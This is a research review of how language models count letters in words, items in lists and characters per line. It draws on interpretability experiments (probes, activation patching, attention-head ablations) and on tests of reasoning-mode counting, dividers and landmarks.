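People rarely write about how words are spelled, so training text contains little direct evidence of it. In *The Strawberry Problem*, Cosma, Rușeți and colleagues (2025) studied how transformers learn spelling. They trained small models on 19 text-editing tasks, 12 of which require knowledge of letters, such as deleting every r from a sentence or writing the sentence backwards. None of the tasks involves counting, so the experiment tests recall of spelling on its own.

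The models got almost nothing right on the letter tasks for a long stretch of training, then improved suddenly. The improvement came later when the vocabulary was larger or the tokens were longer. With a vocabulary of 8,192 four-letter tokens, a model with 10 million parameters had not improved after 750,000 training steps. A model with 45 million parameters needed 180,000 steps, and one with 150 million needed 81,000. When Cosma and colleagues gave the smallest model an extra module that lets each token attend to its own letters, it needed only 77,000. The small model did not learn the letter tasks at all on Wikipedia sentences tokenized with the much larger vocabularies of GPT-2 and Llama 2.

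Large pretrained models learn spelling, but apparently not all of it is available at the first layer. *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025) reports that a token's initial vector does not fully encode its letters, particularly those after the first, and that middle and higher layers reconstruct the rest. If a model recovers the letters only halfway through the network, it has fewer layers left to count them.

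### Repeated letters cause most of the errors

Uzan and Pinter (2025), in *CharBench*, asked seven models how often a given character occurs in a string of 4 to 10 characters and told them to reply with the number alone. The models averaged 77% accuracy, from 62% for Llama 3.3 70B to 89% for GPT-4o. They were less accurate at locating a character, giving the position of its first occurrence correctly 44% of the time and that of its last occurrence 32%. The models seem to encode which letters a token contains better than the order of those letters.

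Accuracy fell as the true count rose. Correct answers had an average correlation of −0.31 with the true count and −0.21 with word length, and the models tended to undercount. Fu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight models and 10,000 words. They asked the models to list each letter in a word with its count, and accepted a word only if every count was right. GPT-4o failed on 17% of the words, and most of the other models failed on more than half. Errors rose steeply for letters that occur more than once, while the word's frequency in ordinary text made almost no difference. The models rarely listed letters that a word does not contain, so Fu and colleagues conclude that they recognise the letters but fail at counting them. The list format helps the models, though, because writing each letter before its count partly spells the word out.

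A model that always guessed 1 would produce much the same pattern. Most letters in an English word occur only once, so it would do well on ordinary words and fail on repeated letters. Fu and colleagues mention this possibility, but neither study reports how well such a strategy would score. Uzan and Pinter balanced their strings by length but do not mention balancing them by the true count. In their test, Mistral 7B scored 72%, ten points more than a Llama model ten times its size, which suggests that the score depends on more than the ability to count.

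The evidence on newer models is anecdotal. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) contains screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini fail on variants of the strawberry question, although leading models answered the original correctly by then. Gemini, for instance, miscounted when the word had an extra r and the question included a confusing remark in parentheses. The paper presents screenshots from January 2026 as evidence that developers trained recent models on the original question. If so, a correct answer to it is weak evidence that a model can count letters in other words. The researchers picked these failures from a few attempts, so the screenshots cannot show how often such errors occur.

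### Does the split into tokens matter?

The usual explanation for these errors is that models process tokens rather than individual letters. In an early test, Zhang, Cao and You (*Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization*, 2024) asked GPT-4o mini to count the a's in random strings of a's and b's. A tokenizer normally merges two to four such letters into one token, so they separated the letters with spaces, commas or quotation marks. Quotation marks give every letter its own token, but spaces and commas often merge with the letter next to them. The table shows accuracy over 1,000 strings for each format and length, both when the model answers immediately and when it first writes out a running count.

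| Format | 10–20 letters, immediate | 10–20 letters, written steps | 30–40 letters, immediate | 30–40 letters, written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separator | 30% | 46% | 6% | 2% |
| Spaces | 46% | 58% | 8% | 11% |
| Commas and spaces | 56% | 55% | 10% | 28% |
| Quotation marks and commas | 51% | 97% | 8% | 56% |

When the model answered immediately, separating the letters helped with the short strings but hardly at all with the long ones. A string of 35 letters contains about 17 a's, and a model that recognises every one of them still has to count them among the other letters. Merged tokens reduced accuracy most when the model wrote its steps out, since a written count depends on the model knowing which letters each token contains. In all the errors that Zhang and colleagues examined in the long strings without separators, the model's count was too low, as one would expect if it overlooked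 letters inside tokens.

Tests on real words, however, suggest that tokenization has little effect on counting errors. *LLM The Genius Paradox* (2024) found that models did no better, and sometimes worse, when a word was split into single-letter tokens than when it was tokenized as usual. In *CharBench*, the number of tokens in a word had an average correlation of only −0.05 with a correct answer. Fu and colleagues found similar error rates for letters that occur twice within one token and letters that occur once in each of two tokens. This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that answers 1 by default would fail equally often in both cases.

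These findings are compatible. A random string of a's and b's has no spelling that a model could have learned, and separators turn it into a list of items. A familiar word consists of tokens whose letters the model already knows to some extent, and a row of single-letter tokens is an unusual way to present it. The correlation in *CharBench* also mostly compares words of a few tokens with words of slightly more, so it does not show how a model would do if it processed letters from the start. Tokenization explains why the model has to recall spelling, but the number of tokens in a word is a poor guide to which words' letters it will miscount. For lists, too, Ait Hou and colleagues found that splitting the entries into more tokens did not lower accuracy.

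### Letter counts inside the network

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, by Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, looked for the letter count in twelve models. These were the Llama, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models in two sizes (2 to 3 billion and 7 to 9 billion parameters), with and without instruction tuning. A typical prompt was "The number of p's in apple is", and the top-ranked next token was taken as the model's answer. The 10,000 prompts were split equally among true counts of 1, 2 and 3, so guessing would be right 33% of the time.

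All the models scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma base models answered 1 almost every time, and the Llama models spread their answers about evenly over the three numbers. Accuracy was lower for words with more tokens, but this doesn't necessarily support the tokenization account, because longer words repeat letters more often, so a model that always answers 1 would show the same decline.

The researchers then trained a linear classifier for each letter and layer and tested it on unseen words. In Qwen2.5 3B, the classifier predicted the number of target letters within a single token with over 90% accuracy in the early layers. At the last token of the word, where the classifier had to predict the total for the whole word, accuracy was above 80% in most layers of every model. At the answer position in Qwen2.5 3B, it was always below 80%. The count therefore seems to form at the end of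 the word and become less distinct by the answer position.

These averages are hard to compare with a guessing rate because Datta and colleagues included a count as a category only if they had 1,000 words with that many occurrences of the letter. For a rare letter, the classifier may only have had to decide whether the word contains it, and a guess would then be right half the time. Words with three e's also tend to be longer than words with one, so a classifier could use length. The result is good evidence that the states contain information about letters, but weaker evidence that they contain a finished count.

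To find out how the information travels, Datta and colleagues used activation patching between pairs of prompts that differed in the word, the letter or both, such as one about the a's in "apple" and one about the p's. Patching attention heads across many layers had mild effects, restoring less than 5% of the model's preference for the right answer. The researchers also examined the heads that restored at least 30% and found no recognisable pattern in what they attended to. They conclude that no head specialises in carrying letter information to the answer position and that the information arrives there in fragments. For scattered records, by contrast, Shan and colleagues identified a limited set of heads that gather them.

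### Late layers and the wrong answer

Datta and colleagues attribute letter-counting errors to suppression in the last layers. They applied the logit lens to about 100 prompts that a model had answered wrongly, and tracked the gap in probability between the model's answer and the right one. In Qwen2.5 3B, the second-to-last MLP block widened the gap by about 4 percentage points, the attention heads of the last layer by 9, and the last MLP block by 8. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of the effect, about 7.5 points, came from the last MLP block. They call these parts a negative circuit, which lowers the probability of a right answer that the model has already worked out.

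A widening gap between the wrong digit and the right one does not prove that the model suppressed a correct count. Every prompt was one the model got wrong, so the gap has to be positive at the end. In early layers the logit lens usually gives all the digits very little probability, so the gap starts near zero and has to open somewhere, even in a model that never had the right count. A layer at which the right digit is ahead would be evidence of suppression. Ait Hou and colleagues found this when Qwen miscounted lists of odd length, but Datta and colleagues do not report such a layer.

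They also point to an attention head in layer 32 of Qwen2.5 3B. Patching it reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 10 to 15%. They say this head is in the last layer, but the model has 36 layers. They patched only on prompts where the model already favoured the right answer, so the result may not describe what happens when the model fails.

The larger models did no better than the smaller ones and showed the same changes in the last layers. Instruction tuning raised accuracy to about 40% at most, and the tuned models mostly alternated between 1 and 2. Datta and colleagues infer that the failure is structural and that scale does not fix it. But they tested only models with 2 to 9 billion parameters that answer immediately, and their finding may not hold for much larger ones. Outside that range, GPT-4o did better than GPT-4o mini in both *CharBench* and the test by Fu and colleagues.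 Llama 3.1 70B was the best open model in Fu and colleagues' test, but size does not help reliably, since Mixtral 8x7B, the second-largest open model there, did worst of all.

### A running count with steps of different sizes

A model can learn to count characters that have no positions of their own if training rewards it enough for doing so. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width, which is common in source code and old emails. The model has to determine how many characters the current line contains, how wide the earlier lines were, and whether the next word still fits. The researchers wrapped prose at widths from 15 to 150 characters, and by the third line the model predicted the breaks correctly at every width.

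Their example is the Gettysburg Address, wrapped at 40 characters, whose first line is "Four score and seven years ago our". If each word forms one token together with the space before it, the character count after each token is 4, 10, 14, 20, 26, 30 and 34. The count rises by the length of each token, which is 4 or 6 characters in this line. The next word, "fathers", would bring the count to 42, so the line has to end before it.

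Several attention heads in the first layer estimate these counts in parallel at every token, instead of adding each length to the previous total. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line and then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Together they approximate the count as the number of tokens times four, the average token length, and correct for longer or shorter tokens. For the seven tokens above, the first estimate would be 28, and the correction would have to add the other 6. Five heads in the first layer predict the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The line break serves as a reference point, much as the start token does in some small transformers trained to count.

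Gurnee and colleagues averaged the states for each count from 1 to 150 and found that the averages lie along a twisting curve. Six directions capture 95% of the variation among them. A straight line would have to be very long to keep 150 counts distinguishable, whereas the curve keeps neighbouring counts apart without making the states much larger. A linear probe still reached an R² of 0.985, so a high R² does not show that a model stores a count along a straight line. If counts of list items also follow a curve, that would help explain why pushing a state along a probe's direction so often fails to change the answer.

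The model uses this curve. Removing the six directions seriously hurt its predictions only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt with 42 characters on the current line, replacing the average state for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the model ended the line. But the model's estimate is imprecise. Probes for the exact count were typically off by 5 characters, and the internal features that respond to particular ranges of the count cover wider ranges as the count grows, so larger counts are harder to tell apart, as they are with items in a list.

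Three differences may explain why the model handles line lengths better than letters. A token's length is a single fixed property, present in its initial vector, whereas a question about letters may concern any of 26 properties. Text with fixed line widths also gives the model practice on every line, while few texts state how many r's a word contains. Finally, an estimate of line length that is off by three characters usually still leads to the right line break, because the error matters only when the next word barely fits, but a letter count has to be exact.

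| | Items in a list | Letters in a word | Length of a line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | One occurrence, such as one "apple" | One letter | One character |
| Own position | Yes | No, letters usually share a token | No, each token adds its length |
| Where the total is held | In unbroken lists, at the last items and separators; for scattered records, probably only at the answer position | Readable at the word's last token, less clearly at the answer position | At every token of the line, on a curved path |
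| Typical failure | Wrong totals beyond a certain length, often a few items off or a favoured number | Repeated letters, with answers that are too low | An estimate a few characters off, which matters when the next word barely fits |

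## Counting in written reasoning

A model that answers immediately has to finish its count in one pass through its layers. Each token it writes before the answer adds another full pass, which can use all the text so far, including what the model has just written. The model could count "apple, apple, apple, apple" by writing "1" for the first apple, "2" for the second and so on, then copying the last number into its answer, so no pass would have to do more than add one.

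Zhang and colleagues compare this procedure to a recurrent network, which updates a single state at every token. A transformer can change a token's state only as many times as it has layers. When it writes the count as text, the next pass turns that text back into a state, so the model can keep adding for as long as it keeps writing. The argument assumes that the model makes no mistakes and has unlimited room to write. The first assumption matters a great deal, since written steps helped GPT-4o mini far more in their letter-counting tests when every letter had its own token.

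*Counting on Thinking* (2026), a study of letter counting, examines whether models form a count when they reason in writing but not when they answer immediately. It relies on the fact that a true count weights every letter equally, so unequal weights show that a model has departed from counting. In experiments on longer texts and lists, results differ sharply between scattered records, lists cut into parts, and unbroken lists of identical items.

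### Looking up one record at a time

Shan and colleagues ran their scattered-record task on 12 groups of models with and without written reasoning. Reasoning raised average accuracy by 28 to 63 percentage points, depending on the group, across tests with 1 to 20 records in passages of 1,000 to 20,000 tokens. With five records in a 1,000-token passage, GLM's accuracy rose from 20% to 100%. Most groups compare the same model with reasoning on and off, but the GLM and Ministral groups compare separate versions, so differences in training may explain part of their gains.

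Long passages remain difficult. When a 20,000-token text contained five records, reasoning raised accuracy from 43% to 93% for Gemma 4 26B and from 17% to 70% for Ministral 3 8B, but only from 33% to 43% for the smallest Gemma 4 model.

Without reasoning, the heads that gather records spread their attention over all the records at the answer position. With reasoning, the model typically lists the records it finds, and Shan and colleagues measured attention at the token just before each list entry. They scored each head by the share of its attention that fell on the record the model was about to write. In one ten-record prompt, a head in layer 25 of Qwen3-8B focused mostly on the next record. Of its attention to records, 92%, 89% and 90% went to that record at three successive entries. They picked this prompt partly because the model's list was complete, so the example doesn't show how common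 the pattern is.

The ablation results are more general. Shan and colleagues switched off the 128 highest-scoring heads in Qwen and the top six in Gemma-4-E4B, from a chosen entry onwards. The error rate on the next entry rose by 60 percentage points in Qwen and 80 in Gemma, compared with 10 and 7 when they switched off the same number of random heads from the same layers. The error rate on the final count rose by 100 points in both models, but switching off random heads also raised it, by 37 points in Qwen and 57 in Gemma. Switching off heads at every later token apparently disrupts the text in many ways, so the result for the next entry is better evidence that these heads look up records.

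The states at the list's entries also separate the counts much better than the states at the records in the passage. On the same 30 Qwen prompts with ten records each, the nearest-average classifier identified the number 98% of the time at the entries and 46% at the records. However, Shan and colleagues chose outputs in which Qwen had numbered its entries consecutively. A state at the end of entry 7 can clearly encode 7 only because the model has just written that number, so the 98% accuracy isn't evidence that the network keeps its own count.

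Written reasoning also makes the count less dependent on what the model is counting. The classifier for answer states lost only 2 points of accuracy in Qwen and none in Gemma when moved from cities to flowers, compared with 17 and 15 points without reasoning.

### Making a model skip a record

Shan and colleagues used unnumbered lists to test whether the network tracks its position in a list without written numbers. Qwen sometimes writes such lists unprompted, and the researchers told Gemma to write each record after the word "FOUND". They then copied the states of one entry over those of the entry before it, at layer 19 in Qwen and layer 21 in Gemma. For example, after Qwen has listed five records, they replace the states of the fifth entry with those of the sixth. Without this replacement, Qwen would write record 6 next. If it relies on the copied states, it should skip record 6 and write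 record 7.

Qwen skipped ahead in this way in 24 of 30 trials and Gemma in 21 of 30. When Shan and colleagues wrote each entry's own states back into it, Qwen skipped in none of its 30 trials and Gemma in 2. After a successful skip, the list continued from the new place without another patch, with the next record in order in all 24 of Qwen's trials and 20 of Gemma's 21.

The copied states therefore determine where the model attends next, but they need not contain a number. The states of the sixth entry also hold the city the model just wrote, and an attention head could find the next record by locating the one that follows that city in the passage. Shan and colleagues acknowledge that the states carry both the count and the content of the record. To list the records in order, the model only has to keep track of its place in the passage, and it can compute the total after the list is complete.

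The model then takes its answer from the list. Shan and colleagues kept the finished list fixed and set the internal states of the records in the passage to zero. Accuracy stayed at 97% for Qwen and 70% for Gemma. When they zeroed the states of the written list instead, accuracy fell to 1% for Qwen and 15% for Gemma. Since zeroing the records did not reduce accuracy, the drop from zeroing the list is easier to attribute to lost information than to the zeroing itself.

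Writing out the records helps even when the model doesn't number them, because it replaces ten records scattered over 10,000 tokens with ten short entries next to each other, which are much easier to count. If the entries are numbered, the model only needs to copy the last number. Shan and colleagues also had models list the records as bullet points with the reasoning mode switched off, and found key parts of the same mechanism, so it doesn't depend on that mode.

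### Small models trained with and without a list

Pretrained models learn to write lists from a wide variety of text. To isolate the effect of the list, Shan and colleagues trained two small transformers from scratch, each with four layers and eight heads per layer. Each training text named three target characters and then gave 256 shuffled characters from Shakespeare, with one to ten targets among them. One model had to write only the total. The other had to list every target character in order of appearance, without numbers, before writing the total. For example, if the targets are T, b and n, the fragment "To be, or not to be" gives the list T, b, n, b and the total 4.

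The model that wrote the list reached 95% accuracy, while the model that didn't levelled off at 21%, though both had the same architecture, inputs and amount of training. A guess would be right 10% of the time if all ten totals were equally common. The model without the list developed heads in its first layer that spread their attention over all the targets. The model that wrote the list developed heads in its last layer that attend to the next target, as heads in Qwen and Gemma do.

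A transformer of this size can do better than 21% without writing. The one-layer models of Behrens and colleagues learned to count tokens almost perfectly, though in lists of only ten, while Shan and colleagues used much longer texts and a small corpus. The list also gives the network far more to learn from, because each entry indicates which character it should have attended to, while a total is a single number for 256 characters. The experiment shows that ordinary next-token training on such lists can teach a model to count accurately, without the reinforcement learning that developers use to train reasoning models.

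### How small errors add up

A written list has a weakness of its own, since one missed record makes the total wrong. Shan and colleagues assume that each of N steps fails independently with probability γ, so the whole count is right with probability

(1 − γ)^N ≈ 1 − Nγ, when Nγ is small

If a model has a 1% chance of a slip at each of 20 records, its accuracy is 0.99²⁰, or about 82%. The approximation 1 − 20 × 0.01 gives 80%. With a 3% chance of a slip at each record, accuracy would be about 54%.

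The chance of a slip on each record grows with the length of the passage, and a larger count gives the model more chances to slip. With five records, Ministral 3 8B was right 97% of the time at 1,000 tokens and 70% at 20,000. Under the formula, these results correspond to slips on 0.7% and 6.9% of records. At those rates, the model would count 20 records correctly 87% of the time at 1,000 tokens but only 24% of the time at 20,000.

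These extrapolations assume that errors are independent, which is doubtful because a model that loses its place may miss several records in a row. The formula also assumes that the model adds up its list correctly and that errors never cancel out, but a model that misses one record and lists another twice still gives the right total.

### Dividing a long list into parts

To help models count lists of identical items, Hasani, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Large-Scale Counting in LLMs through a System-2 Strategy*, split each list into short parts with vertical bars, as in "apple, apple, apple | apple, apple". The prompt told the model to write the number of items in each part ("part1: 3", "part2: 2") and then their sum. The parts had 6 to 9 items for open models and 15 to 25 for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was meant to keep each part short enough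 for the model to count reliably.

Hasani and colleagues tested lists with and without these dividers, and prompts with and without written steps. For undivided lists, the instruction "Let's count step by step" prompted the written steps. The table gives the share of totals that were exactly right.

| Model | Items | Undivided, answer only | Undivided, written steps | Divided, answer only | Divided, written steps |
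|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 11–20 | 38% | 45% | 20% | 95% |
| | 21–30 | 13% | 11% | 13% | 61% |
| | 31–40 | 6% | 3% | 5% | 38% |
| | 41–50 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 24% |
| GPT-4o | 51–60 | 70% | 58% | 37% | 96% |
| | 61–70 | 54% | 53% | 31% | 91% |
| | 71–80 | 56% | 40% | 10% | 87% |
| | 81–90 | 18% | 16% | 11% | 83% |
| | 91–100 | 24% | 26% | 11% | 86% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 51–60 | 52% | 95% | 82% | 97% |
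| | 61–70 | 50% | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| | 71–80 | 44% | 72% | 78% | 95% |
| | 81–90 | 42% | 60% | 75% | 91% |
| | 91–100 | 20% | 60% | 79% | 91% |

Asking for written steps on an undivided list did not help most models, and it lowered Llama 3 8B's accuracy on 11 to 20 items from 80% to 29%. Every model in the table did best with dividers and written subtotals together. This combination raised Gemma 3 27B's accuracy on 41 to 50 items from 0% to 50%. Gemma 3 4B gained little below 30 items because it already counted undivided lists of up to 20 almost perfectly.

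Dividers without written subtotals usually made counting less accurate. The running count restarts after each divider, so the largest count in the list is the size of the largest part rather than the total. The same group had proposed that models answer with the largest count in an undivided list. A model that does the same with a divided list should answer with the size of the largest part. On lists of 11 to 30 items, 44% of Llama 3's errors and 13% of Qwen's equaled that size, so the proposal fits Llama much better than Qwen.

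Two models don't fit this pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved with dividers alone, and Qwen2.5-Math 7B, which was trained for mathematics, scored higher on divided lists of 41 to 50 items when the prompt didn't request written subtotals (75%) than when it did (52%). The "answer only" prompt still included instructions to count each part and add the results, and it didn't forbid intermediate text, so some of these models may have written or reasoned through the subtotals anyway. Gemini's score on undivided lists is surprisingly low given its counting capacity of 119 in Dai and Fan's scan, though that scan used the letter "a" and a different prompt.

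### From part to subtotal to sum

Hasani and colleagues traced the procedure inside Qwen2.5 7B. Using CountScope, which decodes the number held in a single state, they found the size of each part at its last comma. In the first part, the size was also clear at the last item. In later parts, it was less clear there and became easier to decode from the divider.

When the model writes a subtotal, its attention peaks at the last item and last comma of the matching part, mainly in layers 19 to 23 of 28. Hasani and colleagues zeroed the states of these two tokens after the model had read the whole list, and the probability of the correct subtotal fell sharply. When they blocked attention heads one at a time, head 13 in layer 22 mattered most for the subtotals and head 1 in the same layer for the final sum. Few heads had a large effect individually, although many attended to the relevant tokens,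 perhaps because other heads can compensate for a blocked one.

When a model adds up its subtotals, the tokens just before the final number attend strongly to all the written subtotals and only weakly to the original list. To test whether the sum depends on the subtotals, Hasani and colleagues swapped states between two responses. Suppose one response has subtotals 7, 4 and 8, which sum to 19, and the other has 5, 6 and 3, which sum to 14. They swapped the states of the colon, the space and the partition number in the second subtotal's line, in layers 18 to 24. The sums should then become 21 and 12, and the models' probabilities shifted towards these numbers. The written text had not changed, so the models evidently add up what these states encode instead of rereading the text from scratch. The paper reports the effect as average log-probabilities, which don't show how often the new sum became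 the model's answer.

Most errors came from the subtotals, which were right in only 53% of cases for Qwen2.5 7B and 48% for Llama 3 8B, compared with 89% for GPT-4o and 94% for Gemini. Once the models had written their subtotals, Qwen added them correctly 86% of the time, Llama 96% and GPT-4o 100%.

Qwen's accuracy falls more steeply with list length than it would if its errors in each part were independent. A list of 11 to 20 items has about two parts, so 95% accuracy on the list corresponds to about 97.5% per part. At that rate, Qwen should count a list of 41 to 50 items, which has about six parts, correctly about 86% of the time, but it managed only 24%. Errors in the final sum are too rare to explain the difference. Qwen therefore makes more errors per part when there are more parts, even though the parts are no longer than in shorter lists. Hasani and colleagues argue that the method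 in principle removes any fixed upper bound on the count, as long as each part is small enough, but their results for Qwen suggest that the number of parts also matters.

The method is also hard to use because someone has to insert the dividers. A program that puts one after every six to nine items could just as well count the items itself. A model could use lines or paragraphs as dividers where a text already has them.

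### Reasoning about identical items

Dai and Fan tested how well models count an undivided list when they reason in their own way. They compared 90 pairs of measurements, each taken from the same model with its reasoning mode on at medium effort and with it off. From the number of tokens used, they found that eight models reasoned even when told not to, and five didn't reason even when told to. In the remaining 77 pairs, the median change in counting capacity was zero, although the median pair used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on.

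Individual models changed a good deal, with the middle half of the pairs ranging from a loss of 3 items to a gain of 7. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two. Some reasoning models ran out of tokens before they started giving wrong answers, so Dai and Fan repeated 16 scans with four times the token limit. The table shows some of these scans, all cases where the limit mattered, so they are not a typical sample.

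| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, 8,192 tokens | Reasoning on, 32,768 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12 | at least 70 | at least 80 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 36 | at least 96 | 121 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 76 | at least 56 | 93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 320 | at least 264 | at least 331 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | at least 25 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 83 | at least 41 | at least 40 |

With the new results, the median change rises from 0 to 1 item, and 39 models gain while 28 lose. Ten of the 16 scans still gave only a lower bound, so the true gains could be somewhat larger. The DeepSeek models that gained most could count only 10 to 15 items without reasoning. Dai and Fan examined the states of six open-weight models, and capacity rose by 64% and 113% in the two with the noisiest probe readings. Reasoning therefore seems to help most when a model's internal count is poor, and to help little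 when the model already counts well.

The models failed despite writing long reasoning. In six configurations that Dai and Fan examined closely, the models used 9 to 230 tokens per item on lists within their capacity, while writing out each item once would take three or four. Token use jumped beyond that capacity. In one model, the median rose from 1,400 tokens for the ten lists just below capacity to 21,000 for the ten just above it.

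To see where the reasoning goes wrong, Dai and Fan collected stored reasoning texts from 117 configurations. With help from a language model, they sorted all 697 texts that led to a wrong answer into a fixed set of categories.

| What the reasoning text contains | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| A number that the model named before counting, or a description of checks without any counting | 104 |
| A list that the model writes out itself and that no longer matches the original | 247 |
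| A real count with a slip, such as a last group of the wrong size | 151 |
| Repeated recounts up to the token limit, or a result that never reaches the answer | 195 |

In 434 of the 697 cases, the answer did not follow from the visible text. Some correct answers did not follow from it either. One model with a capacity of 132 gave the right total for 198 items after abandoning its tally at 93. It may have had an internal estimate that did not depend on the tally. However, some providers show only a summary of the reasoning, so the visible text may omit part of the counting.

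### The missing landmark

Dai and Fan attribute the zero median to the lack of landmarks in a list of identical items. After writing "37 so far", a model has to find the 38th "a", but that "a" and the commas around it look like all the others, so a head that searches by content cannot find the right place. After writing the record for Lisbon, by contrast, a model can look for the record that follows Lisbon. On this account, written reasoning can extend a running value only if the model can link what it has written to a particular place in the text.

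Dai and Fan gave three models long tasks in which every line is different, such as following a chain of words that point to each other or applying a list of additions and subtractions. Claude Sonnet 5, which can count 89 identical items with reasoning on, followed chains of up to 299 links and applied 320 changes without a mistake. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which can count 115, tracked a machine with four states through 320 steps with 97% accuracy. The number of steps therefore does not limit these two models' counting of identical items. Gemini 3.7 Flash is a weaker example, because it lost track in one of the tasks after 276 steps, fewer than the 352 identical items it can count.

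Reasoning also affects the two kinds of task differently. Dai and Fan had 13 models track four objects through a series of swaps. Reasoning extended the length they could handle in 12 of them, and the median factor was 4.6, compared with 1.07 for counting. With reasoning on, Gemma 4 26B also recovered from the transplant of its internal states between swap histories. It reread the text and gave the right locations in 38 of 39 cases. A model can't recover this way with a list of identical items, because rereading the list means counting it again.

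In the largest group of wrong reasoning texts (247 cases), the model wrote out the sequence or a row of numbers, but its answer depended on where its own text ended rather than where the original list ended. It stopped at a round number in 125 of these cases and continued past the end of the list in 96. One model counted up to 1,000 before writing that it still had to count the actual list.

The copying test raises a problem for this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5 copied lists five times as long as those it can count, so it can step through a uniform list and stop at the right place. If it numbered the items as it copied them, it should be able to count just as far. Dai and Fan reply that copying gives the model an anchor at every token, but numbering should have the same anchor unless the numbers interfere. They might, because each item in a plain copy is a fixed distance from its original,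 and an attention head could find the next item by that distance alone. Written numbers between the items would change the distance at every step. Having the model copy and number the items in separate blocks would test this.

The explanation also concerns the best a model could do, but the median of zero measures only how models performed. In 104 of the wrong texts, the model never really counted, so those cases can't show whether careful counting would have worked.

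Dividers appear to supply at least part of the missing landmark. The label "part 2" refers to a specific place in the list, and Qwen2.5 7B attends to the end of that part when it writes the subtotal. The same model gained almost nothing from written steps when the list had no dividers. But dividers also split the list into parts short enough for the model to count without written steps, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain comes from the landmark and how much from the shorter counts.

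Dai and Fan's reasoning texts help to separate the effect of short groups from that of marks in the text. Many models split undivided lists into short groups on their own, which makes each count small but adds no marks to the original text. In 95 wrong texts, the middle groups were right and the last one had the wrong size. Short groups are therefore not enough if the model cannot find where they end in the text. The vertical bar does not help in itself either. When Dai and Fan put one between every pair of adjacent items, capacity mostly stayed the same or fell, because a mark that occurs everywhere is no more useful as a landmark than a comma.

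The bars between parts are also identical, so a model has to keep track of five bars to find the sixth part. This could be why Qwen makes more errors per part as the number of parts grows. If so, giving each part its own label, such as a letter or a place name, should keep the accuracy per part steady as the list gets longer, while making the parts shorter would add bars and could make the errors worse.
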